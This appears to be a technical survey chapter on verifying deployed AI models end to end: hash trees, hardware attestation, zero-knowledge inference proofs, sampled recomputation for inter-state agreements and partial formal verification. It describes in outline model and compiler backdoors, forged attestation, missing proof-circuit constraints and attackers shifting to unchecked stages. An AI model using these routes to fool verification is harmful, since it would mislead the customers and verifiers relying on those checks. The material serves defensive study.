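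A hash tree divides the image into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes. It hashes each block, packs 128 of these 32-byte hashes into a new block, hashes that, and continues until one hash is left. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, or about 34 million blocks, which four layers of hashes reduce to a single root hash. When the server reads a block, it only has to check the hashes between that block and the root. If someone had changed the neuron's weight from −64 to +64 in the image, the block's hash would no longer match, and the read would fail.

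Customers can use this to detect an operator who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, such as a more heavily quantized one. For an open model, they could also download the publisher's signed files, pack them the same way and compare the root hashes, as long as the packing is reproducible. For a secret model, a constant root hash shows only that the weights haven't changed.

The server checks the weights when it reads them from the disk, so it would miss a trojan that replaces them later, like the one in the traffic-sign accelerator.

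### When someone can open the server

Attacks published since 2025 show that someone with physical access to a server can extract attestation keys and use them to sign false reports.

Intel and AMD responded that such attacks are outside what these products are meant to prevent. That position is consistent, but as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, customers then have to trust the cloud provider not to attack the hardware, and a normal attestation report doesn't show whose building the machine is in. Someone with an extracted key could pass off a computer at home as a protected server.

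*Proof of Cloud* suggests combining the virtual machine's report with one from the server's TPM security chip, and checking that both come from the same physical machine. A verifier can often identify a data centre by its TPMs. An attacker with only the processor's key would then fail the check, though a dishonest provider with access to both chips might pass.

Apple's ledger has a similar purpose. If the service accepts only listed hardware, a key taken from an unrelated Intel processor shouldn't help an attacker. Apple also tries to limit what an attacker gains by compromising one server. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and they carry nothing that identifies the user to the machines that choose the servers. An attacker who controls one server might read some of the requests that reach it, but can't easily direct a particular person's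 requests to it.

Intel's TDX reports use the P-256 curve. If Valsorda is right about that curve's weakness, an attacker may be able to break it and forge the reports without physical access.

### Proving the answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer doesn't need to know what the machine has loaded. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, the operator then proves a statement of this form:

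There are weights w such that commit(w) = c and f(w, x) = y.

Here c is the published commitment, x is the customer's input, y is the answer and f is the network's computation, which both sides have agreed on. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about w beyond what the answer itself reveals. (In the neuron's case that is a lot, since anyone can work out its three constants from three well-chosen answers.)

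To make such a proof, a compiler turns f into a list of equations called a proof circuit. This is a mathematical object and has nothing to do with circuits on a chip. For the neuron, with s for the sum before ReLU, the list could be:

- s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b
- y·(y − s) = 0
- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s

At the input (100, 100), the sum is 8840. The second line then allows only 0 or 8840 as the answer, and the fourth rules out 0.

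A large network has billions of such conditions, and the customer can't check them one by one. Proof systems get around this with random numbers. Write each equation so that its right-hand side is zero, and call the left-hand sides e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. The operator commits to all the values in the calculation, and only then receives a random number r. The customer's program checks a single combination:

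e₁ + r·e₂ + r²·e₃ + … = 0

If the operator has cheated so that e₁ = 6 and e₂ = −2, with every other equation correct, the sum is 6 − 2r, which is zero only if r = 3. With n equations, at most n − 1 values of r can hide an error. Since r is typically chosen from more than 2^100 numbers, the chance that it hides an error is negligible. Further cryptography lets the customer's program check the combination without seeing the individual values.

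A zero-knowledge proof removes the operator's GPU, driver, kernels and compiler from the trusted computing base. If ImpNet's backdoor or a hardware trojan changes the answer, the altered answer doesn't satisfy the equations and the operator can't prove it. A backdoor already in the graph survives because it is part of f. The operator still sees the customer's input, which Apple's design is mainly meant to prevent, so the proof can't replace attestation for private data.

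#### What a proof costs

Qu, Sun and colleagues reported in *zkGPT* (2025) that they could prove a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, more than 180 times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has only about 124 million parameters. The system in *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A GPU needs about a second or less for the run itself, so the proof took at least hundreds of times as long.

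This overhead is too high for a chat service to prove every answer, but it could be acceptable for occasional important decisions. An operator could also commit to every answer and prove only those that the customer later selects at random.

Proof systems do arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap round to zero at a large prime. The network therefore has to be quantized first, and functions such as softmax have to be approximated or looked up in tables. Any robustness proof then has to be about this altered network, as with the rounded neuron.

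#### A new compiler to check

We now have to trust the compiler that writes the equations, as we previously had to trust the GPU compiler. Suppose it leaves out the neuron's last condition, y ≥ s. For the input (100, 100), the answer 0 then satisfies the remaining conditions, because 0·(0 − 8840) = 0. A dishonest operator could return 0 instead of 8840, along with a valid proof.

This mistake is easy to make because numbers that wrap round have no natural order, so the compiler has to replace each "≥" with many smaller conditions on binary digits. Ordinary tests also miss it, since an honest operator still calculates 8840 and proves it. To find it, a tester would have to try to prove wrong answers. In a 2024 survey of 141 vulnerabilities in systems for short proofs of this kind, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues found that missing conditions were by far the most common problem in the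 proof circuits.

Compilers for this task can be complicated. *ZKTorch* (2025), for example, translates a network into a set of basic operations and uses a specialised proof method for each. A mistake in one of those methods, or in how the compiler connects them, could let an operator prove a false answer.

The remedies are the same as for other compilers, including translation validation. For the neuron, a solver could show that the equations never allow any answer but the correct one. Customers could also rebuild the proof circuit from the graph to confirm that the operator used the same one. One advantage of the proof circuit over a GPU binary is that its equations have an exact meaning and don't depend on undocumented hardware.

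### Recomputing a sample

The simplest way to check an answer is to calculate it again on a computer that the operator doesn't control. This is difficult if the operator won't reveal the weights or its customers' data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from AI), proposes a way to do it for an agreement between rival states. One state operates a data centre, and the other, the verifier, wants to know whether it is following the agreed rules:

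1. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator supplies the matching traffic, and the settings needed to repeat the computation, to an isolated facility inside the data centre.
4. In that facility, a computer belonging to each side checks the hashes, runs the model again and compares the outputs. It also checks that the work was allowed.
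5. If both computers reach the same verdict, the verdict leaves the facility and nothing else does.

Cankaya doesn't rely on attestation, because neither state is likely to trust the other's chips, or commercial ones that a government might have tampered with. Each side trusts only its own computer. The parts that both have to trust are simple enough to inspect, such as optical splitters, which are fused glass fibres that copy a light signal. A splitter lets the operator see everything the verifier's devices send out, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm they contain no stolen data.

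The proposal is designed to catch large-scale violations. If the verifier checks one computation in a thousand and the operator runs 5,000 forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is about 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5000). A single forbidden computation would go undetected 99.9% of the time. These odds may be enough to deter a state that would face serious consequences if caught once, but they would do little to reassure a customer worried about one backdoored answer.

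Recomputation works best if an honest rerun gives exactly the same bits. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that achieves this across several kinds of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of floating-point operations. If the two states agreed on such an order, each could write and compile its own kernels. Then, if the operator's compiler had added a backdoor, the two results would differ on any sampled input that contained the trigger. If both sides used the same binary, both would run the backdoor and their results would match.

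The design is still a draft, and Cankaya asks readers to look for mistakes in it. It is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and to work with existing chips. It needs guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody bypasses the network devices, and it can't detect work in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

False alarms may be the hardest practical problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty setting or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the two sides treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but an operator who could blame every mismatch on a fault could cheat with little risk. Cankaya suggests measuring how often innocent mismatches occur before the system goes into use, and agreeing in advance on how much more the operator has to disclose after each mismatch.

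## What the cases share and what a partial check is worth

Nobody has checked a large model at every stage from its graph to the chip. Each method described so far checks some stages and leaves people to trust the others, so anyone who deploys a model has to decide whether a partial check is worth the effort. That depends heavily on whether they are worried about accidents or an attacker.

### The cases side by side

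*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, autumn 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a program running under Linux on a 64-bit x86 processor, the type in most servers. The proof covers the finished binary, including the C library linked into it, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

The other result makes zero-knowledge proofs practical for much larger models than the systems in the previous section. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU work as ordinary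 serving, and a customer needs about 17 seconds to check the proof for a 1,024-token request. The developers also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their soundness theorem, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

The table uses short names for the three questions from the first section. "Meaning" is whether a file does only what its source permits, "identity" is whether it is the file that somebody checked, and "loading" is whether the machine is running it. The last column refers to the four levels of attacker from that section: honest tools with bugs, a malicious model supplier, a malicious tool supplier and a malicious chip maker.

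| Method | Question | Stages covered | Must trust | Withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Isolation Checker | None; it checks the graph itself | Graph | Its rules for ONNX operations; every later stage | Bugs and malicious model suppliers, for leaks within a batch |
| Diverse double-compiling | Identity | Compiler source to compiler binary | Second compiler; whoever reads the source | Malicious compiler binary, if the source is clean |
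| Signed build records | Identity | Every recorded step | Build services and their keys | None of the four; detects swapped files |
| CompCert | Meaning | C syntax tree to assembly syntax tree | Parser, assembler, linker; definitions; Rocq | Bugs |
| seL4 binary check | Meaning | C to binary | ARM model; solvers | Bugs; malicious compiler |
| x86 proof described by Leip | Meaning | Binary | Models of x86 and Linux | Bugs; malicious compiler |
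| TorchLean, TensorRight and Volta | Meaning, over the real numbers | Graph; rewrite rules; one block of a kernel | Connections between the tools; Nvidia's final translation | Bugs, except in rounding |
| CakeML on Silver; light bulb | Meaning | Specification to processor design | Tools that make the bitstream; FPGA | Bugs; malicious compiler |
| Bitstream comparison | Meaning | Netlist to bitstream | Synthesis; format database | Bugs; malicious routing software, except for dormant circuits |
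| Xilinx 7-series encryption | Loading | Bitstream to FPGA | Decryption circuit | None since the 2020 break |
| Private Cloud Compute | Loading | Start-up to running software | Apple's releases and keys; chips | None of the four; stops a dishonest administrator |
| Nvidia's GPU reports | Loading | Firmware and driver microcode | Nvidia | None of the four; detects altered firmware |
| FlashProve | Replaces loading with a proof of the answer | Weights to reply | Verifier; protocol; the model itself | Bugs, malicious tools and malicious chips on the server |

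None of these methods answers all three questions. To rely on a proof like the one Leip describes, for example, a remote customer also needs a hash that identifies the proven binary and attestation that the server has loaded it. Malicious chips are the least covered threat, since only FlashProve withstands them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Childress and colleagues don't set out an argument for their claim that partial formal checks keep their value when the supply chain is otherwise trusted, but a reasonable one has four premises:

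1. Something could go wrong at the stage in question.
2. The check would detect it.
3. The other stages don't spoil the result.
4. People don't become careless about the other stages because of the check.

If all four hold, the deployed model is more likely to have the desired property than it would be without the check.

The condition about trust is meant to secure the third premise, but "trusted" has two meanings. In everyday speech, a trusted tool is one that people have good reason to think works. On that reading the claim is almost trivially true, because the only doubtful stage has been checked. In security engineering, a trusted component is one that the guarantee depends on, whether or not anybody has examined it. On that reading, a proof about the graph holds for the chip only if every later stage works correctly. The value of this conditional result depends on what could go wrong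 in the rest of the chain, which differs between accidents and attacks.

### Two simple models

Suppose five stages lie between a graph and a running chip, and each one independently introduces a serious fault into 2% of builds. The chance that a build has at least one fault is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

A perfect check of one stage lowers this to 1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%. This modest gain is the same whichever stage the check covers, and doesn't require the other four to be reliable. A check that spans several stages lowers the rate further. If comparing the final binary with the graph covered three of the five, the rate would fall to 1 − 0.98^2 ≈ 4.0%. The 2% is only illustrative, and real stages surely differ.

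An attacker, unlike an accident, chooses which stage to attack. Suppose an attack takes 10 units of effort at the first stage, 40 at the second and 50 at the third, and success at any one stage is enough. The attacker will choose the first. A perfect check of the first stage would raise the minimum effort to 40 units, while a perfect check of only the second would leave it at 10.

An attack cost of 40 will deter someone who expects to gain 30, but someone who expects to gain 100 will pay the extra 30 and carry on. If two stages cost 10 each to attack, checking only one of them achieves nothing, and a defender who can afford only one check may be better off spending the money elsewhere.

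The survey's claim is a special case of this second model. If the rest of the supply chain is trusted in the everyday sense, attacking any other stage is too difficult for anyone to try, so checking the one stage that is easy to attack stops the attack. The claim doesn't cover cases where several stages are easy to attack.

Nobody has good figures for how hard these attacks are to carry out, but their rough order is easier to guess. Küchler and colleagues' backdoor and the one by Chen and colleagues, which activates on compilation, both reach victims through a public site where anyone can open an account. The SolarWinds attackers had to break into a company's build server. A hardware trojan needs somebody inside a chip supplier or a factory. People who download models from strangers should therefore probably check the graph and the compiled model before they worry about the chip.

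### Where verified software goes wrong

The first two premises are about whether a stage has faults and whether a check removes them. Compilers offer the clearest evidence. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with a definite meaning. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs when it ran. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code for some valid input.

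Random testing also found errors in CompCert, but they lay outside the part covered by its theorem. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as calling it striking that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they had found in all the other compilers, even after about six years of processor time spent looking. This strongly supports a partial proof as a defence against accidents. It offers little reassurance about attackers, because random tests rarely trigger a backdoor.

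Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified code connecting the proven part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
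| Verified protocols | 0 |

Finding no protocol bugs is impressive because the researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs.

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the surrounding system. Chapar's algorithms, for example, assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, a server applied it twice and overwrote newer data. A user could then see a reply without the request that had prompted it. Chapar's proof was correct, but only for a reliable network. A robustness proof over the real numbers can have a similar limit, because chips don't compute with exact real numbers.

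Two of the bugs in the verification tools were worse in one respect, because they could make a tool accept an incorrect program, and a user would have no reason to doubt the result.

The study covered only three research prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs in other trusted parts. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Jones (2017) makes the more basic objection that the fair comparison is with systems that developers checked by other methods at the same cost. Jones is right if the question is how to spend a budget. The study shows that the proofs removed protocol bugs, but not that they were the cheapest way to do so.

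Later cases fit the same pattern. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes nine years' use of HACL*, a verified cryptography library with about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of supporting C. The specification was wrong twice, but users more often found bugs in the supporting C. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a developer tested a verified version of zlib, a compression library, with generated inputs. According to an extract on the blog jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified program's own code, but they did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses.

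### Narrow checks that found something

A check can also be partial because it covers only one property. Küchler and colleagues' checker, which looks only for leaks within a batch, reached no verdict on 62.5% of the 1,680 models they scanned, but it found leaks in 269. A tool can evidently be useful even if it reaches no verdict on most of its inputs, provided its users don't treat the lack of a verdict as a pass.

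The largest recent example concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to check for crashes. It turned these tests into theorems about every input up to a certain size, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

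The proofs have narrow but explicit bounds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The programs also have only one thread. Within those bounds, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Someone who runs the same library on an x86 server uses a different binary, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, although the bug fixes do.

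Those fixes may be the more immediate benefit. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Random testing rarely tries such inputs. A proof limited to 10 MB would also have missed the bug, so the sizes a proof covers should be checked carefully.

### False confidence

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable because it depends on how people behave. Users may hear "verified" and assume that the whole system is safe, or developers may stop testing the parts that nobody has proved. In the accident model, a small lapse can cancel the benefit. If one stage becomes perfect but the fault rate of the other four rises from 2% to 2.5%, the overall rate is 1 − 0.975^4, or about 9.6%, the same as when all five stages had a 2% fault rate.

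Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, similarly warns that even a verified application may behave in unexpected ways that let attackers in, because its designers can't foresee everything people will do with it. Verifying a program against its specification doesn't protect uses that the specification omits.

It is easy to make the same mistake with attestation, because a valid signature looks conclusive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware, and every later measurement depends on that firmware.

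One reply is to publish the assumptions with the result. For the quantized neuron, a useful statement would be that the C code's output stays within 1910 units of 8840 for inputs within 10 units of (100, 100), that CompCert compiled the code, and that nobody has checked the assembler, the linker or the chip. A customer could then see what remains to be checked. The project in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* similarly lists the kinds of error its proofs address, such as access outside an array or use of uninitialised memory, and doesn't call the library correct.

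Written assumptions also help people and programs look for mistakes, since a reviewer can hardly test an assumption that nobody has written down. In the tests that Help Net Security describes, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. The model found 11 from the code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke. This overstates the benefit for ordinary reviewers, who don't know in advance which rule to examine.

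Another reply is that auditors can use partial proofs to decide where to look. The Ethereum Foundation describes the aim of formal verification as cutting the trusted computing base to a short list of parts that people can examine closely. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines. The researchers' test suite, aimed mainly at those parts, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A neural network toolchain would be harder to audit this way because the unverified parts include Nvidia's closed compiler and the chip. The approach seems practical for a small network on an open processor.

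### Attackers who move to another stage

The attacker model predicts that attackers will respond to a good check by targeting what it doesn't cover, and researchers have shown how this could happen. Krieg and colleagues placed their malicious change at bit generation, after the usual equivalence checks. Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner countered this attack by checking the bitstream, then designed a circuit that becomes active only after the bitstream has passed that check.

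The objection is weaker when attacking a different stage is harder. An attacker who can no longer alter the neuron's weights in a public file may have to bribe a chip designer, and few attackers can do that. Checks that span several stages also help defenders because they leave fewer unchecked stages to attack. For example, comparing the bitstream with the netlist covers placement, routing and bit generation together.

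There is some evidence that incomplete verification can frustrate capable attackers. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a test in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded software built with formal methods into a helicopter's flight computer and invited expert hackers to attack it. The hackers failed to gain control, even though nobody had proved the whole system secure. This was only one exercise, and the hackers presumably had less time and money than a hostile government would.

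Defenders can also make tampering leave evidence at stages they can't verify. Build records and public logs don't stop an attack, but they can show afterwards which step produced a bad file. Suppose records at the first stage give investigators a 40% chance of tracing an attacker who would lose 100 units if caught. The expected cost of attacking there rises from 10 to

10 + 0.4·100 = 50

The second stage, at 40, is now the cheapest, as it would be if the defender had verified the first. If records also cover the second stage, its cost rises too.

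The calculation assumes that the attacker has something to lose. A chip maker or cloud company does, and a government that has signed an agreement might. Someone using a stolen account, like the attackers who put malicious code into Red Hat's repositories, may lose nothing when investigators trace the change to that account. The records also have to be outside the attacker's control, unlike those that a compromised build server signs.
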